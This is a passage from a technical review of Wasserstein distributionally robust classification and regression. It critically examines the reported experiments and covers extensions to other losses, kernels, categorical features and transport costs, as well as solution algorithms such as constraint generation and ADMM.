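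At that point the weights are zero, which removes every large loss but leaves a model that cannot distinguish the classes. The average test loss rose with the radius. Even the true weights have an expected log-loss of about 0.60 in this simulation, so setting the weights to zero raises the average by only 0.09.

A low tail loss is therefore not enough to show that a classifier is good. Setting all the weights to zero would give a lower tail loss than the robust model on five of the six tasks in the table. The real-data results are more interesting because accuracy rose as well. The simulation also has no regularised model for comparison, and any penalty that shrinks the weights would reduce the tail loss.

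### How the parameters were chosen

One NIPS reviewer found the paper's experiments "not so convincing". Another said that the accuracy on real data was essentially the same as the competitors' and suggested measuring the tail loss. The tail losses and the MNIST tests in the table were added in response.

In their reply, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues said that they had fixed κ = 1 in advance for all experiments. This counts in the model's favour, because the gains do not come from tuning an extra parameter. But the weight that κ = 1 gives to label changes, relative to feature changes, differs between data sets. If pixel intensities run from 0 to 1, an average MNIST image has a total intensity of about 100. Under the ℓ1 norm, flipping its label then moves the data point about a hundredth as far as erasing the image does.

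The choice of the radius ε is less clear. According to the reply, it was guided by the out-of-sample theorem, whose constants are unknown, and by the desired confidence and the sample size. Neither the reply nor the paper explains how the regularised model's penalty coefficient was set, or whether the two models used the same radius in each trial.

The same radius regularises more strongly when κ is finite. In the tail simulation, κ = 1 brought the weights close to zero at ε = 0.1, whereas the threshold formula for infinite κ gives a radius of about 0.26 for a typical training set. In the paper's plots of both models against ε on Ionosphere, κ = 1 gives better log-loss and accuracy at all sufficiently small radii. Part of that advantage may arise because the regularised model, with infinite κ, needs a larger ε for the same strength of regularisation. A fair comparison would tune ε separately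 for each model on held-out training data.

The choice of norm may also have produced a weak baseline. The real-data tests measured feature distances with the ℓ1 norm, so the regularised model penalised the largest absolute weight. The comparison included neither the ℓ1 nor the ℓ2 penalty, which the paper names as the popular choices. When a reviewer asked about the norm, the reply was that rerunning everything with the ℓ1 ground norm had not noticeably changed the results, but the real-data tests had already used that norm.

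### The 2019 tests of finite κ

The follow-up paper addressed several of these problems but used support vector machines, so its results are evidence about finite κ in general and only indirectly about logistic regression.

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues first trained linear classifiers on 500 MNIST images to separate 1 from 7, 3 from 8 and 4 from 9. They tested on the remaining 12,000 or so images and averaged the results over 100 trials. They measured distances between images with the ℓ∞ norm and set κ to 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or infinity. At every radius, κ = 0.25 gave the highest accuracy, and smaller and larger values did clearly worse. With pixels between 0 and 1, this value treats flipping a label as the same distance as changing every pixel by a quarter of its range.

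The best accuracy at κ = 0.25 was only slightly higher than at infinite κ, but a much wider range of radii ε came close to it. If this holds more generally, the main benefit of a finite κ is that a poorly chosen ε reduces accuracy less. Choosing κ by its test results slightly overstates the robust model's accuracy, as the paper acknowledges by moving on to cross-validation.

The next experiment used ten UCI data sets with up to 1,000 samples each. The researchers standardised the features, trained on 75% of the data, and chose ε for both models and κ for the robust one by fivefold cross-validation. They repeated this for three ground norms. They measured performance by the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a random positive sample gets a higher score than a random negative one. This measure suits unbalanced data such as Thoracic Surgery better than accuracy, because always predicting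 the common label gives an area of only 50%.

The table averages the paper's scores over the ten data sets. The plain support vector machine averages 81.1.

| Ground norm | Penalty on the weights | Regularised | Robust | Data sets where the robust model is better / equal / worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | ℓ1 | 81.7 | 82.4 | 8 / 0 / 2 |
| ℓ2 | ℓ2 | 82.2 | 82.4 | 7 / 0 / 3 |
| ℓ1 | ℓ∞ | 81.7 | 82.2 | 9 / 1 / 0 |

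The robust model outperforms the regularised one in 24 of 30 comparisons and does worse in 5, contrary to the paper's claim that it is better "consistently across all datasets". Two of the five exceptions are on Ionosphere, where the regularised model scores 89.7 against 89.2 with the ℓ∞ ground norm and 90.4 against 89.9 with the Euclidean one. Two more are on a climate model data set and one is on Thoracic Surgery. The robust model's record is still good, although the three norms are tested on the same data and so don't provide independent evidence.

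The choice of norm matters about as much as the choice of κ. Under the ℓ1 ground norm, making κ finite adds 0.5 points on average. Switching to the Euclidean norm while keeping κ infinite adds slightly more. Under the Euclidean norm, making κ finite adds only 0.2 points.

On the Ionosphere dataset, a finite κ raises the score from 86.0 to 87.2 under the ℓ1 ground norm, which the 2015 tests used. Under the other two norms, a finite κ lowers the score, but both models score above 87.2. So the Ionosphere gain reported in 2015 may well come from a baseline with an unsuitable penalty, though this is not certain because the two papers use different loss functions and scores.

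If the search over κ includes infinity, as it did in the paper's MNIST experiments, cross-validation can always select the regularised model. Where the robust model does worse, cross-validation has probably picked a bad κ from a few hundred samples, a risk that comes with tuning a second parameter.

Most of the reported standard deviations are between 2 and 7 points, far larger than the typical gain. But on two data sets, Liver Disorders and Splice, the plain support vector machine has a standard deviation of 0.0 over 100 trials. Random test sets would make the score vary by more than that, so the researchers probably used one fixed split for these two. If so, the small standard deviations there don't measure how much the results would change with other samples.

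A larger experiment in the same paper used 9,963 photographs labelled with 20 kinds of object. A neural network trained on other images turned each photograph into 1,000 features, and a separate linear classifier detected each kind of object from these features. With a finite κ, the mean average precision, which measures how well a classifier ranks photographs containing the object above the others, rose from 69.9 to 70.7. The robust model was better on 11 kinds of object, equal on 4 and worse on 5, although the paper describes it as better on all 20. Four kinds of object account for about 95% of the total gain, with increases of 1.7 to 5.3 points, and the rest barely changed.

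Neither paper adds wrong labels to the training data. Doing so would be the most direct test of κ, the parameter meant to express distrust of the labels. It would be easy to flip a known share of the labels, train with several values of κ, and see whether the best κ falls as the share rises. Without this test, it is unclear whether the gains come from accounting for label errors already in the data or merely from a better-shaped penalty.

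### Comparison with other ambiguity sets

*Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* compares logistic regression under seven ambiguity sets, including a Wasserstein ball, on records of 299 heart failure patients, with 12 features per patient. For each set, it varies the radius and plots the average log-loss against a multiple of the standard deviation of the log-losses. A large standard deviation means that a small shift of probability towards the samples with the highest losses would raise the average loss considerably.

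All seven curves are similar, and the paper concludes that the choice of ambiguity set is unlikely to matter much on these data. Smooth divergence balls, such as Kullback-Leibler balls, are designed to control the standard deviation, but they do not do visibly better here, probably because all the sets reduce the spread of the losses mainly by shrinking the weights. The curves use only the training data, so they do not show which model would predict best for new patients.

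The paper also questions whether average performance on new data is the right test. It argues that a robust solution is not guaranteed to have a lower expected loss than the ordinary one, and that any improvement is likely to be small. The reason to use it would be that it is less sensitive to errors in the distribution, and a user might accept a slightly higher average loss in return. The 2015 results fit this view fairly well: accuracy rose by at most one point, while tail loss fell by up to 43%. But the training and test data came from the same source, so the results do not measure how well the models perform when the distribution changes.

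## Other losses, kernels, categorical features and transport costs

The derivation of the 2015 program uses only two properties of the log-loss, its convexity and its bounded slope. In 2019 Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues extended the model to every loss with these properties, and to nonlinear classifiers. Later papers changed the type of feature and the transport cost, and the equivalence with a norm penalty mostly no longer holds under those changes.

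### Any convex loss of bounded slope

Let L be a loss that depends on the margin, m_i the margin of sample i, and lip(L) the Lipschitz constant of L. With unrestricted features, training solves

minimise λε + (1/N) Σ s_i over β, λ and s_1, …, s_N

subject to, for every sample i,

L(m_i) ≤ s_i,

L(−m_i) − λκ ≤ s_i,

and lip(L)‖β‖* ≤ λ.

The slope argument from the log-loss carries over. When λ is at least lip(L)‖β‖*, moving a sample never raises the loss by more than λ times the distance moved. If L is convex, no smaller λ works. The slope of a convex function never decreases, so it gets closest to its steepest value far out in one direction. With a smaller λ, moving a sample far enough that way raises the loss by arbitrarily more than λ times the distance. A non-convex loss may be steepest only in the middle, and a long move soon leaves that stretch, so a smaller λ may be enough. The program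 still gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but the bound may be loose.

When κ is infinite, the worst-case loss is the average loss plus ε lip(L)‖β‖*. The log-loss, the hinge loss and a smooth hinge loss that replaces the corner with a parabola all have Lipschitz constant 1, so they have the same penalty at the same radius.

When κ is finite, label flips affect the log-loss and the hinge loss differently. Flipping a label raises the log-loss by the margin m, but it raises the hinge loss by 2m if m is between 0 and 1, and by 1 + m if m is larger. So for samples with margins up to 1, flipping raises the hinge loss more than moving features at the same transport cost when the distance from the boundary is above κ/2, compared with κ for the log-loss. The hinge model is therefore certain to reduce to a plain norm penalty only if κ is at least twice the length of the longest feature vector,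 whereas one length is enough for the log-loss.

Suppose the hinge program has a single feature that must stay between −1 and 1, β is positive, and a sample sits at (1, +1). If λ is below β, the constraints for moving this sample reduce to s_i ≥ 1 + β − 2λ and s_i ≥ 0. The first lower bound is the hinge loss at −1 minus the penalty of 2λ for moving the sample a distance of 2. Both lower bounds are finite, so limiting the feature's range allows λ to be smaller than β.

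### Regression

In regression the output y is a number, and the loss depends on the residual β·x − y. The adversary can now shift outputs as well as features. If a norm measures distances between the pairs (x, y), the worst-case loss is

average loss + ε lip(L)‖(β, −1)‖*.

The extra coordinate −1 is the coefficient of y in the residual. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues apply the formula to three losses:

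| Method | Loss for residual z | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|
| Huber regression | z²/2 up to size δ, then linear with slope δ | δ |
| Support vector regression | 0 up to a tolerance, then linear with slope 1 | 1 |
| Quantile regression | τ\|z\| if the prediction is too low, (1 − τ)\|z\| if it is too high | max(τ, 1 − τ) |

Quantile regression estimates the value that the output stays below with probability τ. The coefficient is ε/2 for the median (τ = 0.5). For the 90th percentile it is 0.9ε, because the adversary perturbs the data on the side where the loss penalizes errors more heavily.

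The output coordinate changes the shape of the penalty. If the joint distance is Euclidean, the penalty is proportional to the square root of 1 + ‖β‖₂², which is nearly flat around β = 0 and grows like a norm for large weights. Because of this flatness, there is no threshold radius at which the weights become exactly zero, as there is for a classifier.

Another option is to add the input and output distances, ‖x − x′‖ + κ|y − y′|. The dual norm of (β, −1) is then the larger of ‖β‖* and 1/κ. An infinite κ gives the usual norm penalty. The 2019 paper favors a finite κ, but the penalty is then the same for all weights with ‖β‖* below 1/κ, because the adversary does best by shifting outputs. If ordinary regression returns weights in that range, the robust model returns the same weights, even if they overfit badly. A finite κ therefore looks like a poor default for regression under this metric.

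### Kernels

A linear classifier cannot separate a cluster of points from a ring that surrounds it. Kernel methods map each x to a vector Φ(x) in a space of much higher, possibly infinite, dimension and train a linear classifier there. They compute only the kernel k(x, x′) = Φ(x)·Φ(x′), never Φ(x) itself. The Gaussian kernel is exp(−γ‖x − x′‖₂²), where γ controls how quickly the kernel decreases with distance.

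The robust problem becomes hard in the original space because the score is a nonlinear function of x. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues therefore solve a lifted problem. They map the training samples to the points (Φ(x_i), y_i), draw the Wasserstein ball around those points, and measure distances in the larger space. The score is linear there, so the general theorem applies. They also show that some optimal classifier has the form

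h(x) = Σ a_j k(x_j, x),

with one coefficient a_j per training sample. If K is the matrix of kernel values k(x_i, x_j), the margin of sample i is y_i Σ_j K_ij a_j, and √(aᵀKa) takes the place of ‖β‖*. The program has 2N + 1 variables even if the space has infinitely many dimensions.

The lifted ball contains points that are not Φ(x) for any x, so the two problems differ. A growth condition on the kernel links them. It requires a concave function g, with g(0) = 0 and slope at least 1, such that

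‖Φ(x) − Φ(x′)‖ ≤ g(‖x − x′‖₂) for all x and x′.

The optimal worst-case loss of the original problem at radius ε is then at most that of the lifted problem at radius g(ε). To see why, take any distribution in the original ball and lift it. A move of distance t becomes a move of at most g(t). If it also flips the label, the total cost is at most g(t) + κ, which is no more than g(t + κ) because g has slope at least 1. Since g is concave, the average of these costs is at most g(ε). (For regression with a Euclidean distance on (x, y), the lifted radius is √2 g(ε).)

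For the Gaussian kernel, g(z) is z times the larger of √(2γ) and 1, so γ = 2 doubles the radius. The Laplacian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − x′‖₁), requires more caution because it can enlarge a small radius much more. With four features and γ = 1, g(0.01) is 0.2, which is 20 times the original radius. Polynomial kernels of degree above 1 satisfy the condition only if the data are bounded.

With a Gaussian kernel, distinct training points are linearly separable in the larger space, so plain kernel logistic regression has no finite solution and needs some regularization or robustness. But the lifted ball overestimates the worst-case loss. Gaussian scores never exceed √(aᵀKa) in absolute value, so the worst-case log-loss over the original ball stays bounded as the radius grows, while over the lifted ball it grows without limit.

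Every Φ(x) has length exactly 1 under the Gaussian kernel. By the earlier argument about the longest feature vector, any label-flipping cost κ of 1 or more therefore gives the same log-loss classifier as infinite κ, so a user who wants to allow for label errors has to search for κ below 1.

### What goes wrong with categorical features

Many features are categories, such as a patient's blood type or the day of the week. Belbasi, Selvi and Wiesemann (2023) report in *It's All in the Mix* that 240 of the 496 classification data sets in the UCI repository have discrete features. The usual encoding turns a feature with k possible values into k − 1 zeros and ones. The 2015 model would treat these as ordinary numbers, but its adversary could then move them to values that match no category.

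Selvi and colleagues illustrate the effect using an example with no intercept and a single feature, which is either −1 or +1 and has a true weight of 1. They compare a model that treats the feature as binary with one that treats it as continuous. In both models, changing the feature from −1 to +1 counts as a distance of 1, and κ = 1.

A short calculation gives both solutions. Let p be the share of training samples whose label equals the feature. As in the earlier example with a bounded feature, the adversary in the binary model gains only half as much per unit of budget, β instead of 2β. Setting the derivative of the worst-case loss to zero shows that the predicted probability of the matching label is

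- p − ε if the feature is binary, and
- p − 2ε if the feature is continuous.

Selvi and colleagues set ε = 1/(2√N). With 250 samples and p at its expected value of 0.731, the estimated weight is 0.84 in the binary model and 0.70 in the continuous model. In their 2,000 simulated runs, the true weight of 1 lay outside the middle 70% of the continuous model's estimates at every sample size. More data did not help because the bias in the formula shrinks like 1/√N, as does the sampling error of p, so the continuous model's bias stays at about 2.3 standard errors. The binary model's bias is also not negligible, at 1.1 standard errors.

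The feature value of 15,312 comes from the same example, with β fixed at 1. No distribution attains the supremum, so Selvi and colleagues follow a sequence of distributions that approaches it and stop when the moved mass is 1/2,000 of one sample, or 0.000002 of the total. The remaining budget of about 0.0306 is enough to move this mass 15,311 from its starting point at 1. The calculation measures the step from −1 to +1 as 2, not 1. The size of the feature value means little because it depends on where they stopped; at a tenth of that mass, it would have been about 158,000.

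The hinge loss gives less extreme values because it reaches its steepest slope at a finite margin. Belbasi and colleagues simulated 10,000 training sets of ten samples with one binary feature, again coded as −1 or +1. At a radius of 0.85, the continuous model's worst-case distribution typically put about 6% of its mass on an impossible feature value. The magnitude of that value averaged 2.3 and ranged from 1.5 to 7.5.

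Halving the radius of the continuous model corrects the over-shrinking for a single binary feature, but with many features, tuning the radius may not be enough. Belbasi and colleagues generated problems with 20 samples and 20 binary features, chose the radius by cross-validation, and varied the number of features the model treated as binary. For all six losses they tried, including the log-loss, average test loss tended to fall as that number rose.

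### A program of exponential size

The mixed-feature model of Selvi and colleagues adds a third part to the ground metric, the number of categorical features that change. (They also allow a power of this number.) Their derivation follows the 2015 one, except that it splits each sample's mass by combination of categories as well as by label. For each combination, only the numerical features can still move, and the old lemma removes them. The result is

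minimise λε + (1/N) Σ s_i

subject to, for every sample i and every combination z of categories,

loss(x_i, z, y_i) − λ d(z, z_i) ≤ s_i,

loss(x_i, z, −y_i) − λκ − λ d(z, z_i) ≤ s_i,

and ‖β_num‖* ≤ λ.

Here z_i holds the recorded categories of sample i, d is the number of these categories that differ in z, and β_num holds the weights of the numerical features. The weights of the categories no longer appear in the norm constraint and affect the problem only through the finite list of possible category changes.

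Twenty binary features have 1,048,576 combinations, so 100 samples give about 210 million constraints. Yet Selvi and colleagues prove that an algorithm can solve the problem to any fixed accuracy in polynomial time. The ellipsoid method, a classical algorithm for convex problems, works without going through every constraint, as long as it has a fast routine that takes a candidate solution and either finds a violated constraint or confirms that there is none.

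Such a routine exists because the loss depends on the categories only through the margin, and the transport cost only through the number of changes. For each sample and label, it works as follows:

1. For each categorical feature, find the alternative value that lowers the margin the most, and record the reduction.
2. Sort the features by this reduction, largest first.
3. For every count from zero to the number of categorical features, change that many features from the top of the list and compute the loss minus the transport charge. The largest result identifies the most violated constraint.

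With 20 features, this checks 21 candidates instead of more than a million. It has to try every number of changes, because stopping at the first change that lowers the penalized loss can miss the worst case. Suppose a sample has margin 3 and three binary features whose changes lower the margin by 2.5, 1 and 0.4, with a penalty of λ = 0.45 per change. The loss minus the total penalty is 0.049 with no changes, 0.024 with one, 0.074 with two and −0.109 with three. The first change lowers this value, but it also moves the sample to a steeper part of the log-loss, where the second change raises the value above where it started.

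The fast routine depends on the shape of the loss. For an arbitrary loss, the problem is strongly NP-hard even with one sample and no numerical features, because the loss could encode any integer program with zero-one variables. Belbasi and colleagues extend the routine to other convex losses and to regression. A regression loss can rise in both directions, so they check the largest and smallest possible scores for each number of changes.

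### Generating the constraints

Because the ellipsoid method is too slow in practice, Selvi and colleagues start with few or no constraints of the first two kinds, solve this smaller problem, add the most violated constraint of each kind and solve again. The smaller problem's optimal value is a lower bound on the true optimum because it omits constraints. Raising the s_i enough to repair the violations gives an upper bound. The algorithm stops when the two bounds meet, which always happens eventually but could take exponentially many rounds in the worst case.

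On 14 UCI data sets with only categorical features, the method took between 4 and 4,246 seconds with κ = 1, whereas plain logistic regression never took more than 9 seconds. The longest run was on Splice, which has 3,189 samples and 60 features. Such long run times are a serious drawback if one also has to try several radii.

Belbasi and colleagues proved that the model is equivalent to one with bounded continuous features. For binary features coded as 0 and 1, this means letting each value vary between 0 and 1, with |u − u′| as its distance. Each training sample sits at a corner of this box, so if the transport cost is a simple count of changes, the distance from the sample is linear over the box. Since the loss is convex, the loss minus the transport cost is also convex and reaches its maximum at a corner, where every value is a real category. The constraint-generation method therefore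 also solves the bounded problem when the training data sit at the corners, which removes the earlier difficulty with the log-loss and bounded features in that case.

This equivalence does not make computation faster. For the hinge loss, the bounded model has a convex program of polynomial size, but constraint generation was much faster. With 2,500 samples and 30 features, three quarters of them categorical, constraint generation took a median of 1.2 seconds, compared with 147 seconds for the bounded program. The log-loss first needs a piecewise-linear approximation. With 500 samples and a quarter of the features categorical, an approximation with only five pieces took 42 seconds, while the exact problem took 0.16 seconds.

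### Why no norm penalty reproduces the mixed model

With numerical features and infinite κ, the adversary adds ε‖β‖* to the average loss, regardless of the data. When the adversary changes a categorical feature, the added loss depends on where the sample already lies on the loss curve.

Selvi and colleagues prove this with a single sample, which has one numerical feature x, one binary feature equal to 0, and the label −1. For infinite κ and a radius below 1, the worst-case loss is

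log-loss + ε max(|β_num|, g),

where g is the amount by which the log-loss rises if the binary feature changes to 1. Suppose the numerical weight is 1, the categorical weight is 2 and the intercept is 0. At x = −3 the model classifies the sample confidently and correctly, so g is only 0.26 and the adversary adds ε. At x = 3 the sample is badly misclassified, g is 1.96 and the adversary adds 1.96ε. A regulariser is a function of the weights alone, so no regulariser can produce both values.

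That argument rests on a single example. Belbasi and colleagues later proved that, for any training set with both numerical and categorical features and any of the convex losses they consider, no regulariser reproduces the model once the radius is large enough. At small radii, a regulariser sometimes can. In the example with a single binary feature, the adversary adds exactly εβ to the loss for positive β, until ε reaches p, the share of correctly classified samples, and none are left to flip.

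### Test results with categorical features

Selvi and colleagues randomly split each of the 14 categorical data sets 100 times, trained on 80% of the samples and chose the radius and the Lasso (ℓ1) penalty by fivefold cross-validation. The table gives average test errors for some of the data sets. "Continuous" is the 2015 model applied to the encoded categories. In the table's robust models, κ equals the number of features.

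| Data set | Plain | Lasso | Continuous | Mixed | Mixed with Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 29.6% | 29.1% | 29.4% | 28.6% | 28.8% |
| SPECT (heart scans) | 18.8% | 17.8% | 18.7% | 17.5% | 15.8% |
| Hayes-Roth | 17.0% | 18.7% | 16.4% | 16.1% | 17.8% |
| Lymphography | 21.2% | 17.4% | 17.8% | 16.7% | 17.0% |
| House Votes | 6.6% | 4.5% | 5.5% | 5.4% | 5.2% |
| Audiology | 14.2% | 3.1% | 7.5% | 14.4% | 3.9% |
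| Average of all 14 | 10.4% | 9.2% | 9.6% | 9.8% | 9.0% |

The mixed model has a lower error than the continuous one on 12 of the 14 data sets, but its average error is higher, entirely because of Audiology. On that data set, which has 226 samples and 92 weights, the Lasso penalty greatly reduces the error, while the mixed model alone does not. Without Audiology, the average errors are 9.4% for the mixed model, 9.7% for Lasso and 9.8% for the continuous model. Treating categorical features as categorical seems to help, though usually by less than half a percentage point, and it does not replace an ℓ1 penalty when few features matter.

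Selvi and colleagues report that one of their methods is best on 12 of the 14 data sets. This counts four variants of the mixed model, and choosing the best one after seeing the test results somewhat overstates their performance. The significance tests also treat overlapping random splits as independent, so they are only approximate, as Selvi and colleagues acknowledge.

Belbasi and colleagues ran a similar comparison on eight data sets, using all the data and then half of it, and also tuned κ. With all the data, the average error for the log-loss was 15.0% for plain logistic regression, 14.8% for the ℓ2 penalty and for the continuous model, and 14.2% for the mixed model. With half the data, the mixed model's lead over plain logistic regression grew from 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points, but its lead over the continuous model did not grow. Robustness in general helps more when data are scarce,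 but these results do not show the same for the exact treatment of categories.

### Squared and other transport costs

The type-p Wasserstein distance raises each distance moved to the power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. A larger p penalizes long moves more heavily. At a radius of 0.1, the adversary can move 1% of the mass by 10 in a type-1 ball, but only by 1 in a type-2 ball. In a type-∞ ball, the adversary can move all the mass, but no part of it by more than 0.1.

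For p above 1, the transport charge eventually outgrows any loss of bounded slope. The adversary then no longer sends a sliver of mass far away, and λ can be smaller than ‖β‖*. At small radii it makes small moves and concentrates them on the samples where the loss is steepest. The worst-case log-loss is approximately

average log-loss + ε‖β‖* (average of u_i^q)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Here u_i is the steepness of the log-loss at sample i, which equals the probability the model gives to the wrong label. The formula follows from Hölder's inequality, with the budget spread so that equality holds. Penalties of this kind measure how much the loss varies around the data. Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026), in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*, credit Gao, Chen and Kleywegt with linking Wasserstein balls to several such penalties, including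 those on the gradient and on the total variation of the loss.

The earlier example with four samples, β = 2, ε = 0.1 and trusted labels shows how much the type matters.

| Type of ball | Increase in the worst-case loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.073 |
| ∞ | 0.054 |

A user who changes the type therefore has to choose the radius again. The change can also remove the protection that motivated the 2015 model. With the two samples (1, +1) and (−1, −1) and a type-∞ ball of radius 0.1, the adversary can move the points only to 0.9 and −0.9. They are still separable, so scaling β up drives the worst-case loss to zero and training has no finite solution. A type-2 ball of the same radius keeps β finite but penalizes it only weakly. For large β, the adversary does best by moving 0.25% of the mass to the other side, so the worst-case loss rises by 0.0025 per unit of β, compared with 0.1 for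 type 1.

### Losses with unbounded slope

The squared loss of linear regression has no Lipschitz constant, and its worst-case expectation over a type-1 ball of radius ε is infinite for any nonzero β. Moving a mass of ε/t by a distance t keeps the distribution inside the ball but raises the expected squared residual by about εt‖β‖*², which grows without bound as t increases. Stefansson and colleagues note that the same happens for type-p balls with any p below 2.

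For p of at least 2 and trusted outputs, they prove that the worst-case loss is the maximum of

(1/N) Σ (|r_i| + t_i‖β‖*)²

over all nonnegative t_i whose p-th powers average at most ε^p, where r_i is the residual of sample i. Each sample moves as a whole by a distance t_i, in the direction that enlarges its residual. At p = ∞ every t_i equals ε. At p = 2 the best t_i are proportional to the residuals, which gives the formula mentioned earlier, the square of the root mean squared residual plus ε‖β‖*. With the ℓ∞ ground norm, minimising this is equivalent to square-root Lasso.

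Expanding the squares shows that both cases add 2ε‖β‖* times a typical residual size, plus ε²‖β‖*², to the ordinary loss. The typical size is the root mean square of the residuals for type 2 and their mean absolute value for type ∞. For residuals of size 1, 1, 1 and 5, these are 2.65 and 2, so a single outlier increases the type-2 penalty more.

Because the penalty scales with the residuals, the user can choose a good radius without knowing how noisy the outputs are. This was known for p = 2 and p = ∞, and Stefansson and colleagues extend it to all p in between. With a suitable radius, the average squared error of the fitted values at the training inputs shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. It shrinks like 1/N if few weights are nonzero and the features satisfy a further condition.

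Quantile regression is unusual in that it keeps an exact norm penalty for every p. Zhang, Mao and Wang (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression*, consider a model with an intercept and allow both features and outputs to move. The optimal worst-case loss is the minimum over the weights and the intercept of

average loss + cε‖(β, −1)‖*.

The constant c is max(τ, 1 − τ) for type 1, √(τ(1 − τ)) for type 2 and 2τ(1 − τ) for type ∞. All three equal 0.5 for the median, and they are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.18 for the 90th percentile.

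The constants for p above 1 have the same form as the approximate penalty for the log-loss. Once the intercept is fitted, the loss has slope 1 − τ at a share τ of the samples and slope τ at the rest. The constant c is the q-th root of the average q-th power of these slopes.

For p above 1, the robust model has the same β as the penalised one but a different intercept. At the 90th percentile with a type-2 ball, its predictions are higher by 1.33 ε‖(β, −1)‖*. This can help because small samples tend to underestimate high quantiles, and Zhang and colleagues report better results than the penalised model at small radii. They also prove that, for p above 1 and with the intercept free, the quantile loss is the only convex loss of the residual, up to shifting and rescaling, whose worst case equals the ordinary optimum plus a fixed multiple of the radius for every distribution.

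### Minimising the worst-case error rate

All the losses so far stand in for the error rate. Nam Ho-Nguyen and Stephen Wright studied what happens if training minimises the worst-case misclassification probability itself, and arrived at a norm penalty with a non-convex loss. The result follows from the earlier linear program for this probability, which minimises λε plus the average of the s_i. With trusted labels and a type-1 ball, s_i is 1 for a misclassified sample and max(0, 1 − λ m_i/‖β‖*) for a correct one. Rescaling β changes no prediction, so one can choose its length to make ‖β‖* equal to λ. Training then minimises

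ε‖β‖* + (1/N) Σ ramp(m_i), where ramp(m) = min(1, max(0, 1 − m)).

The ramp loss equals the hinge loss for correctly classified samples, but never exceeds 1. Because the ramp loss is never above the hinge loss, the objective of a norm-penalised support vector machine is an upper bound on the worst-case error rate over the ball. The bound can be very loose when some samples are far on the wrong side of the decision boundary.

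Capping the loss reduces the influence of outliers. If a third sample (10, −1), perhaps a labelling mistake, is added to the pair (1, +1) and (−1, −1), and ε = 0.1, the support vector machine returns β = −0.1, which classifies the outlier correctly and the other two samples incorrectly. Logistic regression also returns a negative weight. The ramp loss, which is capped, returns β = 1 and misclassifies only the outlier, even though the model treats every label as correct.

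The ramp objective is harder to optimise. In this example, β = −0.1 is also a local minimum, with a value of 0.68 compared with 0.43 at β = 1. A descent method that starts from a small negative weight would stop there.

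## Algorithms for solving the problem

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues wrote the convex program of Theorem 1 in the modelling language YALMIP and solved it with IPOPT, a general-purpose nonlinear solver. They report that training on 1,000 samples took 9.2 seconds, compared with 4.2 seconds for regularised logistic regression and 2.1 for the plain version. At that speed, trying 20 radii on each of 100 training sets takes about five hours, and training time grows much faster than the number of samples.

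### Why a general solver slows down

IPOPT is an interior-point method that solves a system of linear equations involving all the variables and constraints in every iteration. The program has one variable s_i and two nonlinear constraints per sample, and λ appears in half of these constraints, so the samples cannot be handled separately.

The problem is easier to solve when κ is infinite, because it reduces to regularised logistic regression, for which many fast methods exist. When κ is finite, the label-uncertainty term max(0, m_i − λκ) adds a kink for each sample, and its position depends on λ.

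*A First-Order Algorithmic Framework for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, by Jiajin Li, Sen Huang and Anthony Man-Cho So, timed the direct approach on problems with 100 features. The general solver took 288 seconds for 5,000 samples and 1,165 seconds for 10,000, so doubling the data roughly quadrupled the time.

Each s_i appears only in its own two constraints, so a purpose-built interior-point solver could eliminate these variables with little computation, leaving a system of about n + 1 equations. Koh and colleagues had already built a specialised interior-point method for the ℓ1 penalty. Li, Huang and So instead chose a first-order method, which uses only gradients. It needs many more iterations than an interior-point method, but each one takes much less computation.

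### An outer search over λ

Their method starts from the form of the problem without the s_i:

minimise λε + (1/N) Σ [log(1 + exp(−m_i)) + max(0, m_i − λκ)] subject to ‖β‖* ≤ λ.

The log-loss is smooth, but the kinked term and the norm constraint are not. If λ is fixed, only β remains to be found. Let q(λ) be the minimum of the objective over β for that λ. The objective is jointly convex in β and λ, so q is convex, and a one-dimensional search can find its minimum.

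Such a search needs an interval to start from. Li, Huang and So prove that the optimal λ is at most 0.2785/ε. They work through the optimality conditions for the ℓ1 ground norm and say that other norms are similar, but a scaling argument covers every norm at once. Multiply the optimal β and λ by a common factor t. The norm constraint still holds, so the derivative of the objective with respect to t must be zero at t = 1. This gives

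λε = (1/N) Σ [m_i/(1 + exp(m_i)) − max(0, m_i − λκ)].

The function m/(1 + exp(m)) never exceeds 0.2785, so the optimal λ is at most 0.2785/ε. For the two samples (1, +1) and (−1, −1) with ε = 0.1, this bound is 2.785, and the optimal λ is log 9 ≈ 2.2.

Golden-section search then narrows the interval. It compares q at two interior points and discards the end piece that cannot contain the minimum, which leaves 62% of the interval. It places the points so that each later step can reuse one of them and compute only one new value of q. Fifteen steps shrink the interval to less than a thousandth of its original length. The method therefore solves the inner problem for β perhaps 15 to 30 times, so its speed depends on how long each solution takes.

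### The inner problem and ADMM

In the inner problem, every kinked term depends on the whole vector β. Li, Huang and So separate the terms by giving each margin its own variable μ_i:

minimise (1/N) Σ [log(1 + exp(−μ_i)) + max(0, μ_i − λκ)]

subject to μ_i = y_i β·x_i for every sample i, and ‖β‖* ≤ λ.

The alternating direction method of multipliers (ADMM) solves problems of this kind by letting the two sides of the equation μ_i = y_i β·x_i differ for a while. It adds a quadratic penalty of strength σ on the difference and a price v_i per unit of difference for each sample. It then repeats three steps:

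1. Hold μ fixed and update β. This is a least-squares problem with a limit on the norm of β. Under the ℓ1 ground norm, the limit is simply that no weight may exceed λ in absolute value.
2. Hold β fixed and update μ. The samples no longer interact, so each μ_i is a separate problem in one variable.
3. Adjust each price in proportion to the remaining difference, so that a difference which persists becomes more and more expensive.

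The method is called "linearised" because step 2 replaces the log-loss with its tangent at the current μ_i, which gives an explicit formula for the update. The method first computes the best μ_i while ignoring the kinked term. If the result is above λκ, the method lowers it by 1/(Nσ), but not below λκ. Earlier linearised versions of ADMM added a second quadratic term, with its own step size to choose, to keep μ close to its previous value. Li, Huang and So drop this term because the penalty on the difference already stabilises the update.

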